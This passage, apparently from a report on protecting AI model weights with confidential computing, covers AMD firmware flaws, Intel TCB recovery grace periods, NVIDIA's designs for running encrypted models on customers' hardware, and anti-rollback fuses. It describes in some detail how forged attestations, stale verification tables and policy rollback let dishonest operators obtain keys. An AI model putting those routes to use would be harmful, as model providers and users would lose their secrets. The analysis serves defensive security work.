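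Shen and Qin demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan. MilanLaunchy doesn't work on AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips, but BadFuse can start from any flaw that lets an attacker run code on the secure processor. If the later chips also lack write protection on their fuses, another such flaw could expose their root secrets.

### A fix without a new SVN

AMD disclosed a flaw of this general kind on 11 August 2026 in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), also known as bulletin SB-3033. The bulletin covers Milan and the two generations after it. AMD thanks Shen for the report, which makes the bulletin easy to mistake for a fix for the root secret extraction.

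The bulletin appears to cover a different flaw. Its attack requires physical access, while MilanLaunchy and BadFuse need only software. AMD released the Milan fix on 2 December 2025, a month before Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy and four months before they reported BadFuse. The bulletin doesn't mention the fuses or the root secret. It states that the flaw could let an attacker run code on the secure processor, but doesn't explain how.

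The Milan fix is in version 1.0.0.J of the firmware package. According to the bulletin, this package didn't change the boot loader's SVN, so a verifier can't tell whether a machine has been repaired by requiring a minimum boot loader SVN. AMD's February 2025 fix for the microcode flaw was easier to check, because a verifier only had to require an SVN of 24 for Milan's SEV-SNP firmware.

For SB-3033, AMD instead refers to bit 5 of the attestation's platform information, a field that records settings such as whether memory encryption covers the whole system. A verifier that requires the fix now has to check that this bit is 1, as well as checking its minimum SVNs.

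AMD introduced the bit before the fix, in its December 2024 *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*. It was a response to an attack in which a memory module reports a larger size than it has. Two addresses can then refer to the same physical memory, and an attacker can use one to overwrite data protected at the other. The firmware checks for such duplicates at startup and sets bit 5 if it finds none. The Milan firmware with this check dates from 2024, so a machine that never received the December 2025 package could presumably set the bit too. AMD doesn't explain how a verifier can distinguish a machine with the package from one without it. An operator can look up the package version in its own inventory, but a remote key service can't trust a hostile host to report it correctly.

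The bit is also easier to forge than an SVN because it isn't used to derive the signing key. If the flaw lets an attacker take control of the boot loader in an unrepaired package, they could sign a current-looking attestation and set bit 5 themselves. That boot loader has the same SVN as the repaired one and receives the same secret from the chip. AMD's description is too brief to tell whether the flaw gives an attacker this control. If it does, the check would catch only unpatched machines that nobody has attacked yet. A higher boot loader SVN would have given the repaired package a key that the old one couldn't compute.

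Leaving the SVN alone does save operators from having to get new certificates. AMD may also have seen less need to raise it, because it considers the attack outside SEV-SNP's threat model and describes the fix as an extra layer of defence. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD declined to fix another attack that requires access to the motherboard. A developer who worries about physical attackers therefore has to read each bulletin to find out whether a fix exists and how to check for it.

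Verifiers will probably have to check more such flags. Documentation for the Linux kernel (2026) describes a new list of bits in which AMD's firmware records the fixes it has verified on a machine. The bits can mean different things on different chips, and AMD explains them in its security bulletins. Linux shows the list to the host. A key service can use it only if the bits also appear in the signed attestation and the service's policy language can test individual bits as well as compare version numbers.

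## Intel's platform updates: a year in which old firmware can still pass

A key service that accepts AMD machines has to set its own minimum SVNs and raise them after each security bulletin. Intel does more of this work for verifiers by publishing signed tables of acceptable SVNs for each type of processor. A verifier compares every attestation with the table for that processor type. When Intel fixes a flaw, it issues a new table that marks the old firmware as out of date, a process it calls TCB recovery. However, Intel keeps several tables valid at once, and a verifier that doesn't request a particular one gets a table that leaves out the past year's fixes.

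### How a table turns SVNs into a status

Each row of a table is a TCB level, which lists an SVN for every component and a status. The verifier starts with the newest row and stops at the first one whose SVNs the machine meets or exceeds. A simplified table with two components might look like this:

| Microcode SVN | TDX module SVN | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | UpToDate |
| 12 | 5 | OutOfDate |

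The TDX module is Intel's software for managing protected virtual machines, and it runs in a special processor mode that the host can't reach. A machine that reports 12 and 5 meets the second row but not the first, so its status is OutOfDate. The previous table, from before Intel fixed the module, gave 12 and 5 the status UpToDate, so a verifier that still uses that table passes the same machine.

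Some statuses fall between these two. Intel uses ConfigurationNeeded for a machine with current firmware and a risky hardware setting, such as hyper-threading left on. SWHardeningNeeded means the firmware is current but the enclave's code must include a protection. Intel warns that its tables can't show whether the enclave has that protection. A developer who approves exact measurements can check for it before approving a release. A policy that names only the signer would also accept an older release without the protection.

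### What the default accepts in December 2026

Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* gives two dates for each update. On the first date, Intel discloses the flaws and offers the new table to verifiers that request the "early" version. Twelve months later, the table becomes the "standard" version, which verifiers get by default.

| Update | Early | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
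| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

Update 21 is the latest Intel has listed. A newer one would also become the default only after twelve months, so a verifier on default settings uses table 20 in December 2026.

The default verifier gives the status UpToDate to a server with a fifth-generation Xeon processor, version 1.5.16 of the TDX module and the BIOS that update 20 requires, because 1.5.16 is the module version Intel lists for that update. But Intel fixed further flaws in version 1.5.24 and disclosed them on 10 February 2026. Intel's advisory that day rated some of them as high severity, including one that could let the host's hypervisor gain extra privileges. Google, in a security review of TDX 1.5, found a way to leak the module's confidential memory. A developer who assumes a hostile host can't dismiss flaws like these,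 yet by early December they have been public for almost ten months, and the default table will leave them out for another two months.

Requesting the early table solves only part of the problem. On 11 August 2026 Intel disclosed more high-severity flaws in the module, affecting version 1.5.28 and earlier on the same processors. A server with 1.5.24 has these flaws but still meets the requirements of update 21. The same day, Intel wrote that a TCB recovery "is planned" for a separate flaw in its Xeon 6 processors, but gave no date. Until Intel issues a table that covers a flaw, the status won't reflect it. A developer can set a separate minimum for the module's SVN, but this helps only if Intel raised the SVN with the fix.

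Once Intel ends support for a processor, it gives the chip no positive status from the next TCB recovery onward, but it notes that this assumes the verifier requests a newer table. On default settings, an unsupported chip can keep passing for up to a year longer.

### How the gap grew, and Fortanix's complaint

At first, Intel checked SGX attestations itself and applied the same grace period to everyone. Software companies disagreed about how long it should be, and some wanted none. Intel then introduced a scheme in which verifiers download the tables and check attestations themselves, so that each could choose its own rule. In guidance from August 2023, Intel wrote that a new table normally became available six to eight weeks after disclosure, or on the day of disclosure to anyone who set the "update" option.

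In *Act now*, a post for Fortanix, Beekman (2025) wrote that the gap between valid tables had previously been at most six weeks. Intel kept the outdated table valid for up to six months after disclosure in the March 2024 recovery, and for up to twelve months in the November 2024 recovery.

The long overlap created a problem even for verifiers meant to use the newest table. Intel's terms require production systems to get tables through a cache instead of contacting Intel for every check, and the machine's operator may run that cache. An operator who hadn't installed the latest fixes could supply the older table. Its Intel signature was genuine, so a verifier that relied only on Intel's signing certificates couldn't detect that a newer table existed.

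The expiry date doesn't prevent this. According to Intel's guide to setting up TDX, a table expires 30 days after download, but an operator can download a fresh copy of the older table every month for as long as Intel offers it. This has the same effect as a state rollback, except that Intel keeps the old data valid.

An operator can extend the twelve-month delay to about thirteen months by downloading the outgoing table the day before the change and using it until it expires, as Intel describes in its 2023 guidance. Intel's verification library can also accept expired tables if the verifier's owner chooses to ignore the warning.

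Fortanix raised the problem with Intel in September 2024. In April 2025, Intel began publishing a signed list of TCB evaluation data numbers. A table's number goes up with each recovery, so a verifier can use the list to check whether the table it has received is recent enough. Scott_R_Intel explained that verifiers can also request a table by number if it falls between the early and standard ones. In March 2026, for example, the early table was 21 and the standard one was 18, so a verifier that wanted 19 or 20 had to request it by number.

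A key service can now require table 21 and reject a machine whose operator supplies table 20. Somebody has to raise that number after each recovery, as with a minimum SVN. The service can avoid this manual step by getting the signed list from Intel and requiring the highest number on it. It shouldn't accept the list from the machine's operator without checking its age, because an old list would omit the newest table.

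Verifiers can override the default. Intel's own verification service, Trust Authority, applies each new table as soon as Intel publishes it. In December 2026 it would report the server with module 1.5.16 as OutOfDate, while a verifier on default settings would report it as UpToDate. A developer who pays someone else to verify attestations therefore needs to ask which table that verifier uses.

### Why some fixes load at run time and others need a restart

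Microcode isn't stored permanently in the processor, so the machine has to load it each time it starts. The operating system can fix the flaw by loading a newer version later in startup. On older SGX machines, however, this didn't change the SVN in the attestation, because the processor had already derived its attestation keys from the SVN of the microcode that the BIOS loaded. As with AMD's versioned keys, the processor couldn't produce keys for a higher SVN, so the machine couldn't prove that it had the fix.

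*SoK*, a study of SGX attacks and updates by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, better known as SGX.Fail, describes the delays this caused. For three of six SGX flaws, Microsoft released the fix through Windows within a week of disclosure. But to attest as up to date, a machine needed a new BIOS from its manufacturer. Manufacturers have to test a BIOS on each product because a bad one can damage the motherboard.

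The researchers downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and searched them for the relevant microcode. HP's median delay after disclosure was 25 days and Lenovo's was 125. The median manufacturer took 52 days to cover half of its products. These figures cover only the time until a manufacturer posted the update, which owners then had to install by hand.

Intel has since added an instruction, EUPDATESVN, that raises the SVN on a running SGX machine. The operator loads the repaired microcode, stops every enclave, runs the instruction and starts the enclaves again. Stopping them first prevents an enclave that ran on the flawed microcode from passing as one that started on the repaired version.

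What the operator has to do now depends on the component:

| What Intel fixed | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| TDX module | Loads a new module while virtual machines keep running, or restarts if the host's software doesn't support this |
| Microcode that can load at run time | For SGX, stops all enclaves and raises the SVN; for TDX, updates in place if the host's software supports it; otherwise restarts |
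| Microcode that must load from the BIOS | Installs a new BIOS and restarts |
| Authenticated code module, signed code that the BIOS carries | Installs a new BIOS and does a cold reset |

After a fix to firmware other than the TDX module, the operator must also register the machine with Intel again.

Update 21 fixes only the TDX module, which some operators can update without interrupting any virtual machines. Others can't yet, and Intel's setup guide still lists this kind of update among features to add as they become available. Update 20 is more disruptive because one of its fixes needs a new BIOS on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons. By default, Intel gives operators twelve months to install either update.

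### Secret Network and PowerDVD

SGX.Fail also shows how attackers can use the time before a new table takes effect. Secret Network sent its consensus seed, the 32-byte secret behind its encryption keys, to every new node that passed attestation. On 9 August 2022, two groups of processor flaws that could leak data from enclaves, xAPIC and MMIO, became public. Intel planned to change the status of affected machines by 7 March 2023, almost seven months later.

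In the meantime, van Schaik and colleagues bought an HPE server with an affected Xeon, kept the old microcode on it and registered it as a node. Intel's attestation service still reported the machine as trusted, so the network sent it the seed. The researchers used the xAPIC flaw to recover the key that sealed the seed on disk. To protect users' privacy, they decrypted only their own data, including a hidden image they had created for the test. The network had never changed the seed, so they could have read every private transaction since the network introduced them in 2020.

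The network checked for known vulnerabilities but relied on Intel's status to do so. Its community also believed that the flaw didn't affect the network. The documentation required a kind of server hardware that the published attack hadn't covered, but the network accepted other machines too.

The researchers told SCRT Labs on 3 October. Two days later the company stopped new nodes from joining, which kept the seed from reaching more machines but couldn't remove it from those that already had it. The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022) reported that an upgrade on 2 November blocked vulnerable machines. SCRT Labs needed Intel's help for this because Intel doesn't publish which identifiers in an attestation correspond to which processors and microcode. The network also moved to a new seed, but van Schaik and colleagues advise treating all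 earlier transactions as compromised.

Secret Network said that, to its knowledge, nobody had exploited the flaw before the fix. The researchers' website, SGX.Fail (*How Stuff Gets eXposed*), says there is no way to know for certain. An attacker would have joined as an ordinary node and read the seed on their own machine, so there was no obvious way to detect this. After the researchers' report, Intel brought the change of status forward to 29 November for some machines, but it did not take effect for popular servers and desktops until January 2023.

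The study's other case is PowerDVD, then the only PC program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs. Its maker, CyberLink, ran a service that sent disc keys to an SGX enclave after attestation. Here Intel correctly reported machines as out of date, but CyberLink still accepted them.

The researchers took an unpatched PC with a Skylake processor and extracted its attestation key using Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018. The key let them forge an attestation for PowerDVD's enclave while running its code outside SGX. CyberLink's server sent them the disc keys, and they played an unmodified film on a Linux computer with no SGX support. A service that releases model weights on the same terms would also release the data key in response to a forged attestation.

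Van Schaik and colleagues think CyberLink put compatibility ahead of security, since many of its customers would struggle to install a BIOS update. They suggest giving small groups of customers different keys, so that CyberLink could revoke a leaked key without affecting everyone. For weights, the equivalent is a separate data key at each site.

### Whether a weight key needs a grace period

Intel's reason for grace periods fits PowerDVD well. Intel argues that enforcing a new table immediately could deny service to a large share of users, because their machines wouldn't have the update yet. The original scheme also kept machines anonymous, so a software company often couldn't contact their owners, let alone update their computers.

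The argument is weaker for model weights. A developer that serves a model from several hundred machines knows where they are and can require the operator to update them. A machine that can't get the key is out of service until someone updates it, but the developer can't recall a key that has leaked from a vulnerable machine. RAND's rule for well-protected models gives production systems seven days to install critical updates, while Intel's default gives them 365. Intel rated the February flaws as high severity rather than critical, so RAND's deadline might not apply to them, but a year is still hard to justify.

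Enforcing the early table on the first day has risks too. A developer who rents machines can't install a BIOS on them. If the cloud provider hasn't finished updating when the table changes, all the machines still waiting will simultaneously lose the ability to restart their enclaves.

The new table may also be wrong. Scott_R_Intel explained in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that table 19 required a new BIOS for certain processors when loading microcode at run time should have been enough. Intel issued that table in mid-May 2025 and scheduled the correction for 8 August. During those twelve weeks, only verifiers that had chosen the early table or requested number 19 rejected machines that had already been repaired. Fixes can have problems too. After functional problems on some products, Intel postponed enforcing an update it had planned for 19 July 2022.

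Some operators are ready on the first day. Flashbots, which runs Ethereum infrastructure on TDX machines, reported in *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) that it had fixed the flaws in all affected systems before Intel disclosed them. It had not yet updated some other hosts, where it judged that nobody was in a position to exploit the flaws.

A developer can request the early table and set a shorter grace period. For example, the key service could accept the previous table for seven days after a new one appears and then require the new one. That should be enough time for a fix to the TDX module. A BIOS fix may take the manufacturer longer, and then the developer has to decide whether to extend the period or move the model to machines without the flaw. Update 19 didn't affect fifth-generation Xeons, so a developer whose fleet included them could have moved the model there.

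Intel's sample policy for Trust Authority works differently. It accepts an out-of-date machine until seven months after the date of the machine's TCB level. The clock starts when Intel published the old level, not when it disclosed the new flaw, so the real grace period depends on how far apart the updates were. If the levels carry Intel's disclosure dates, the policy gives these results:

| Machine's level | Next update | Policy accepts the machine until | Time after disclosure |
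|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (13 May 2025) | 12 August 2025 | 13 December 2025 | About 4 months |
| 20 (12 August 2025) | 10 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 30 days |

If the next update came more than seven months after the last, the machine would have no grace period. A developer who wants a seven-day grace period after every disclosure has to count from the date of the new table.

Another of Intel's samples rejects a machine if certain security advisories apply to it. This would let a developer tolerate a minor flaw and block a serious one, but it relies on a complete list of advisories. From update 18 until a fix in late 2025, Intel's verification library sometimes left out advisories for the TDX module, although it still reported the status and date correctly. In August 2026 Intel disclosed a vulnerability in the same library that could make it return too little detail for a customer's security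 check. A policy should therefore use the advisory list only to reject more machines, not to accept one that is out of date.

A table can't protect against an attack that Intel doesn't intend to fix. After researchers broke SGX on third-generation Xeons with an attack that Intel considers outside SGX's protection, Secret Network stopped accepting new nodes, changed its seed again and limited access to a list of known, trusted machines. A weight developer can similarly restrict a policy to the AMD chips in its own servers.

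## NVIDIA's design for proprietary models on customers' machines

A developer that serves a model from its own fleet can order a firmware update and change the key release policy on the same day, but when the model runs in a customer's building, the customer installs the firmware. In 2026 NVIDIA, the main maker of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large models, published two reference designs for the second case. In both, a model provider sends encrypted weights to hardware that the customer controls, and a key service releases the data key after attestation. One design uses whole virtual machines, and the other uses confidential containers, which run programs inside small protected virtual machines managed with Kubernetes, a common system for running software on many servers.

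According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the first design, AI companies protect their weights by selling access over the internet, but some customers want to keep their data on machines they control. With an enclave on the customer's hardware, the provider keeps the weights secret and doesn't see the prompts or responses.

According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the container design reached its first general release in May 2026 and is ready for production use. NVIDIA describes tests of the virtual machine design on Dell servers with eight GPUs each, with Fortanix supplying the verifier and key service.

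### Who controls the updates, the measurements and the key

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives the platform operator (the customer or a company working for it) control of the host and "firmware rollout". The model provider controls the key release policy and the guest image, the software that starts inside the virtual machine. A key-release authority holds the reference values, which are the approved measurements and versions that the verifier compares with each attestation. The provider either runs the verifier and key service itself or hires someone to do it, according to NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*.

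Five separately versioned parts have to pass before the key service releases the key:

| Part | Who updates it | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Processor firmware and microcode | Platform operator | SVNs in the AMD or Intel attestation |
| GPU firmware | Platform operator | Measurements from the GPU |
| GPU driver | Whoever builds the guest image | Measurements from the GPU, and the guest image's measurement |
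| Guest image | Model provider for virtual machines; software vendor and platform operator for containers | The enclave's measurement |
| Model server, the program that runs the model | Model provider | The guest image's measurement for virtual machines; a separate hash for containers |

The NVIDIA driver runs only inside the enclave, so in the virtual machine design the provider can fix a driver flaw by shipping a new guest image. The provider can't fix a flaw in the processor or GPU firmware, because only the operator can install firmware updates.

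The customer operates the machines, so it has to test each firmware update, take machines out of service and deal with anything that breaks. If it doesn't, the model provider's weights may be stolen. The customer has some reason to patch, since its own data passes through the same enclave, but its administrators can often see that data anyway. NVIDIA considers theft by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk to a model provider, and here that owner also decides when to patch. A dishonest customer who knows of a firmware flaw therefore gains by leaving it unpatched.

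The split also puts the customer at a disadvantage. NVIDIA's protections don't cover vulnerable code in the provider's model server, and the customer can't fix that code because the key service would reject the altered image.

NVIDIA is less clear about who approves measurements for containers. The provider is supposed to define them, but in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* the software vendor and the platform operator register them with the verifier. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* also gives those two parties control of the key service's configuration. An operator with that access could approve an old guest image with a known flaw, or leave its existing approval in place. A provider that wants to protect its weights from the operator should be the only party able to register and delete reference values.

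The provider also needs its own copy of the key service's log. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* describes sending a record of each key release, with the image version and measurement, to a security monitoring system that the platform operator runs. If the operator started a retired release to steal the weights, the provider would have to rely on the operator's own records to find out.

Some machines shouldn't receive the key even if the operator patches them promptly. Both designs support AMD's Milan processors, and Shen and Qin's attack lets anyone who controls a Milan host forge an attestation with current SVNs. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks from its threat model, although the hardware is in the customer's building.

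### How NVIDIA publishes and withdraws measurements

NVIDIA creates a reference integrity manifest for each build of its driver and GPU firmware. The manifest is a signed file of the measurements a GPU should report when it runs that build. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service that hosts these files lists what the GPU measures, including its hardware configuration, firmware, state after startup and the driver's microcode.

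The check works like this:

1. The enclave collects measurements from the GPU.
2. The verifier downloads one manifest for the driver version and another for the GPU firmware version.
3. It checks NVIDIA's signature on both and asks another NVIDIA service whether the certificates behind the signatures are still valid.
4. It compares the GPU's measurements with the manifests.

A provider can run this check itself or use NVIDIA's remote attestation service, which returns a signed result. Either way, the provider has to trust NVIDIA's description of its own parts. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the technology, found that most of the code is closed, so a provider can't rebuild it to confirm which code a measurement represents.

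A match shows that the driver is genuine, but the driver may still be out of date. The IETF reproduces a sample listing from the manifest service that includes driver 535.104.05, while NVIDIA's virtual machine design requires version 580 or later. The provider has to set its own minimum version, as it would with a policy that checks only an enclave's signer.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* explains that NVIDIA can withdraw a build by revoking the certificate that signed its manifest. Revocation invalidates every manifest signed with that certificate. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists three possible answers from the certificate service: good, revoked and unknown. A revoked certificate can come with a reason. One standard reason, "certificate hold", is a suspension that the issuer can later lift. The provider therefore has to decide in advance whether a suspended driver may still receive the key.

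A withdrawal protects the weights only once the verifier learns about it. The verifier can include a random number in its request and require the same number in the response, which stops anyone from replaying an old "good" response. But a site without an internet connection can't query NVIDIA and has to store manifests and certificate data in advance. NVIDIA sells caching software for this, and warns in its terms of use that it may update its data more often than a customer's cache does (NVIDIA, 2026). The terms require companies that offer a product based on cached data to tell their users about revocations "promptly", but don't set a deadline in days. If the platform operator runs the cache, it can delay news of a revocation, just as an operator can by supplying Intel's older table. The provider can avoid this by running the verifier on its own site and contacting NVIDIA directly.

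### How Trustee stores and checks reference values

The container design uses Trustee, an open-source verifier and key service from the Confidential Containers project. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes Trustee's three programs. The key broker receives requests and releases keys, the attestation service checks the evidence, and the reference value service stores the approved values. Confidential Containers' *Reference Values* describes a tool for adding these values that is kept separate because the person who supplies them may not administer Trustee. This suits a provider that hires another company to run the key service but wants to approve software releases itself.

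Trustee refuses requests without valid hardware evidence by default, but that rule accepts any genuine enclave, whatever software it contains. The provider has to add a policy that compares the evidence with reference values. Red Hat's *7.13. Trustee 값, 정책 및 시크릿 구성*, a page from the Korean edition of its manual, gives a sample policy that starts with poor grades for the machine's software and hardware. It improves the software grade if the enclave's measurement is on one list, and the hardware grade if the SVN is on another.

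The sample checks whether the SVN matches an entry in a list, so if the list contains only 3 and 4, a machine with SVN 5 fails even though its firmware is newer. Confidential Containers also lets users store reference values as integers, so a provider can write a rule that accepts SVN 4 or higher.

Trustee can also import NVIDIA's manifests, but the importer doesn't verify their signatures, so somebody has to do that first. Imported values expire after twelve months by default. This eventually removes a forgotten GPU firmware version, but a year is a long time to keep accepting firmware with a known flaw.

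NVIDIA's procedure is weakest on withdrawing approval from old images. For a new guest image, NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires the responsible party to record the new measurements, approve the policy change and "preserve rollback values". Those values can be kept on file but shouldn't stay in the active policy. The procedure includes retiring old keys but doesn't mention deleting old measurements. The acceptance tests include an image that nobody approved, but not one whose approval the provider has withdrawn. A provider should add a test for a withdrawn image and run it after every update.

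### Thirty-six combinations

Suppose a provider accepts three processor firmware levels, two guest images, three GPU drivers and two GPU firmware versions, and approves each part separately. The key service then accepts

3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations

If the provider has tested four of them, it releases its key to 32 others that it has never tried.

The operator may not be able to start all 36 combinations, because that requires an enclave that can load a driver from outside the measured image. If each guest image contains one driver, as in NVIDIA's virtual machine design, choosing the image also fixes the driver, which leaves 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. In the container design, the model server is another part with its own approval, so accepting two servers would double the total.

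Genuine hardware and software don't always work together. Some of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off faulty memory channels, which changes their measurements. NVIDIA warned that drivers before 550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so a healthy GPU with a genuine driver can fail attestation. In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) published release notes for a new driver, then revised them the same month to correct the GPU firmware version needed for confidential computing on its Blackwell GPUs. *CVM Base Image and Binary Building*, part of the instructions for NVIDIA's federated learning software, FLARE, describes one pairing of host and guest operating systems as "the only tested combination".

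These failures only cause outages. A worse problem arises when one part is safe only in combination with another, as with Intel's SWHardeningNeeded status. Suppose the second processor firmware level needs a protection that only the newer guest image has. The firmware and the older image are both on their lists, so the key service accepts them together. With three drivers and two GPU firmware versions, this unsafe pairing occurs in 1 × 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 of the 36 combinations. The operator chooses the firmware and which approved image to start, so a dishonest operator can pick one of the six.

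The provider can instead approve whole combinations of components. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* would be a good starting point because it records the processor, GPU, guest image, driver and other layers of a tested system together. NVIDIA intends the template as a record of what somebody deployed, but a provider could turn each completed profile into one entry in its policy.

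Testing can delay an urgent fix. Suppose all three drivers have a serious flaw, NVIDIA releases a fourth, and the enclave loads drivers separately from its image. Assume the provider needs half a day to test each combination.

| | Each part approved separately | Four whole combinations approved |
|---|---|---|
| Entries to add for the new driver | 1 | 4 |
| Combinations this admits | 12, all untested | 4, all tested |
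| Testing time | None required | 2 days, or half a day for the most common combination |
| Entries to delete afterwards | 3 drivers | 4 combinations |

With separate approvals, the provider can admit the fix within minutes, but if it also deletes the old drivers at once, machines that haven't updated can't restart. With whole combinations, the provider must either leave the flawed combinations in the policy during the two days of testing or delete them and accept that some customers can't restart their models.

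Processor firmware causes a different problem, because the customer installs it. If the provider approves only whole combinations, a customer who installs an urgent firmware fix on the first day can't get the key at the next start and suffers an outage, because the provider hasn't yet approved any combination that includes the fix. A minimum SVN avoids this by accepting newer firmware automatically.

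The two methods can be mixed. The provider builds the guest image and knows which firmware it needs, so it can attach the conditions to the image. In a simplified form of the language Trustee uses for policies, a rule might be:

```
allow if {
  guest_image == "G2"
  processor_svn >= 24
  gpu_firmware in {"F1", "F2"}
}
```

All three conditions must hold. The driver is part of image G2, so it doesn't need a separate line. A second rule for image G1 could require a higher processor SVN or allow only one of the GPU firmware versions. New processor firmware passes without an edit to the rule, so the provider accepts some untested combinations, but only with processor firmware at least as new as the version it tested.

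Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* lists separate policies for the processor's attestation, the GPU's attestation and access to keys. A condition that links processor firmware to GPU firmware belongs in the key access policy, where the results of both checks are available.

### When the customer does not update

Suppose AMD fixes a flaw that lets a host read an enclave's memory, and one customer doesn't install the new firmware. The provider can raise the minimum SVN and refuse to release the key to that customer's machines. In NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, a model whose key the provider has disabled fails to decrypt when it starts. The customer can avoid this by leaving a running model on. Since most firmware updates need a restart, the refusal gives a customer who has delayed the update another reason to delay it.

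The key service also has to receive the refusal. In the virtual machine design described in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the provider loads its keys and policy into a service on the customer's premises. If the customer disconnects that service from the internet, the service keeps applying the old policy. A provider can run the key service on its own site instead, but then the customer can't restart the model during a network failure.

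The provider can deal with machines that never restart by limiting how long an enclave may use the key. The guest image would make the enclave erase the key and the weights after 24 hours unless it passes a new attestation. If the enclave renews every 12 hours, it can keep running through a key service outage of at least 12 hours. Once the provider raises the minimum SVN, an outdated machine stops serving the model within a day. The enclave needs a clock that the host can't slow down, or the operator could stretch the 24 hours indefinitely. NVIDIA describes regular attestation "heartbeats" in the Fortanix version as a signal for operators to monitor, not as a condition for keeping the key.

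A time limit doesn't help if the operator has already used the flaw to read the key. A separate data key for each customer doesn't help either, because the customer already has the encrypted files that its key opens. All customers receive the same weights, so the weights can leak through whichever customer is slowest to patch.

The provider may still accept the risk for a while, for example if the flaw is hard to exploit or the customer is a hospital that depends on the model. It should then put an end date in the policy, as in Intel's sample rule for out-of-date machines, and limit the exception to that customer's processors. For its most valuable models, it could offer the customer access over the internet until the machines are up to date. The customer would then have to send its data to the provider, which it bought the hardware to avoid.

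## Remembering which version is current: fuses, counters and replicas

A provider that raises its minimum SVN relies on the key service to store the new number. If an attacker can restore an older copy of the policy, a retired release regains access to the weights, and the attacker doesn't have to forge an attestation or break a signature. This is true whether the key service belongs to a cloud provider, runs on the developer's own machine or runs in an enclave. The current minimum therefore has to be stored where the attacker can't restore an earlier value.

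### Fuses in the chip

Caliptra is an open design for a chip's root of trust, the part that checks the rest of the firmware when the chip starts. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes how it uses two numbers for each piece of firmware. The running SVN comes with the release and is covered by the maker's signature. The chip stores the minimum SVN in one-time fuses and rejects any release with a lower running SVN.

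In the specification's example, a device runs firmware with SVN 10 while its fuses hold a minimum of 7. If release 10 crashes on one model of server, the operator can get the server working again by reinstalling release 9. If the fuses already held a minimum of 10, release 9 could never start on that chip again, and the server would be unusable until the maker shipped a repaired release with an SVN of at least 10. An operator therefore has good reason to try new firmware on a few machines, then on the whole fleet, and raise the minimum only afterwards.

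Until then, an attacker who controls the flash memory or the update server can roll back to an earlier release too. Releases 7, 8 and 9 each lack at least one security fix that release 10 has, and the attacker can install whichever has the most useful flaw.

A key service can make up for much of this. Caliptra also uses the running SVN in attestations, so a service that requires SVN 10 can refuse a device running release 8, even though the chip started that release. This protects a weight key the device has yet to request, but not one it already stores.

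Operators can delay raising the fuses for only part of the firmware. The chip raises the fuses for Caliptra's own firmware, and for the signed manifest that lists the chip's other firmware, to match a higher SVN as soon as it accepts a release with one. An operator who wants a trial period for either of these would need a build that contains the fix but still has the old SVN, and a verifier couldn't tell that build from the flawed one by its SVN.

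For other components, the maker can add a second signed list that gives each one a running SVN and a minimum. The list is part of a firmware image, so raising a minimum requires a new image. If an image has no list, the chip skips these SVN checks. A maker who introduces the list should therefore raise the manifest's SVN in the same release. Otherwise, an attacker could presumably avoid the checks by reinstalling the previous image.

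Fuses also run out. Each increase burns one more bit, and the recommended layout stores every bit three times, because a faulty fuse is much more likely to stay at 0 than to turn into a 1. CHIPS Alliance sets aside 32 bits for each component:

32 bits ÷ 3 copies ≈ 10 increases

A component's running SVN has to fit in the same range, so with this layout it can increase only ten times over the chip's life. Makers whose fuses have built-in hardware redundancy can use all 32 bits.

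The record is safe only if the ability to burn fuses is restricted. On AMD's Milan chips, Shen and Qin reached the root secret through a boot loader function that writes fuses. In Caliptra, only permanent code burns the SVN fuses, and it runs before any replaceable firmware starts. Caliptra also has a fuse that turns off rollback protection entirely for development, and CHIPS Alliance warns manufacturers never to set it on production devices.

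### Version records in trusted firmware

A server may run many enclave programs, each with its own releases, and a chip has too few fuses to record the current version of every program. Keyfort keeps this record in software instead. Wilde and colleagues added Keyfort to the security monitor, the trusted firmware that manages enclaves on RISC-V chips.

The monitor stores an identifier and the latest version number for each program. When the host tries to start an enclave, the monitor rejects any older version and any newer version that hasn't gone through the update procedure. The host can therefore run exactly one version of each program, with no gap like Caliptra's between 7 and 10.

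An update takes four steps:

1. The operator schedules the update, and the monitor loads the new release without letting it run.
2. The old release encrypts its data under a one-time key, which the monitor derives from a random number and the measurements of both releases.
3. The monitor pauses the old release and activates the new one, which decrypts the data.
4. The new release confirms that it has the data. The monitor records the new version number and destroys the old enclave.

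If the confirmation doesn't arrive in time, the monitor destroys the new enclave and resumes the old one. After the fourth step, the operator can return to the old code only by shipping it again under a higher version number.

Keyfort adds about 750 lines of code to the monitor. Of these, 540 handle updates and moves between machines, 160 handle version records and counters, and 50 keep time. The version record takes up 16 bytes per program. Wilde and colleagues measured the rest on a small RISC-V board with a four-core, 1.5 GHz processor:

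| Operation | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Update with up to 16 KB of data | 0.6 to 0.7 seconds, with the service down for under 10 milliseconds |
| Update with 1 MB of data | 3.5 seconds, with the service down for 2.9 |
| Using a counter when reading or writing a 16-byte file | 0.88% to 1.63% extra time |
| Using a counter when reading or writing a 1 MB file | Under 0.01% extra time |

An enclave that hands over only a 32-byte weight key would be at the low end of this range, although the new release would still have to load the weights.

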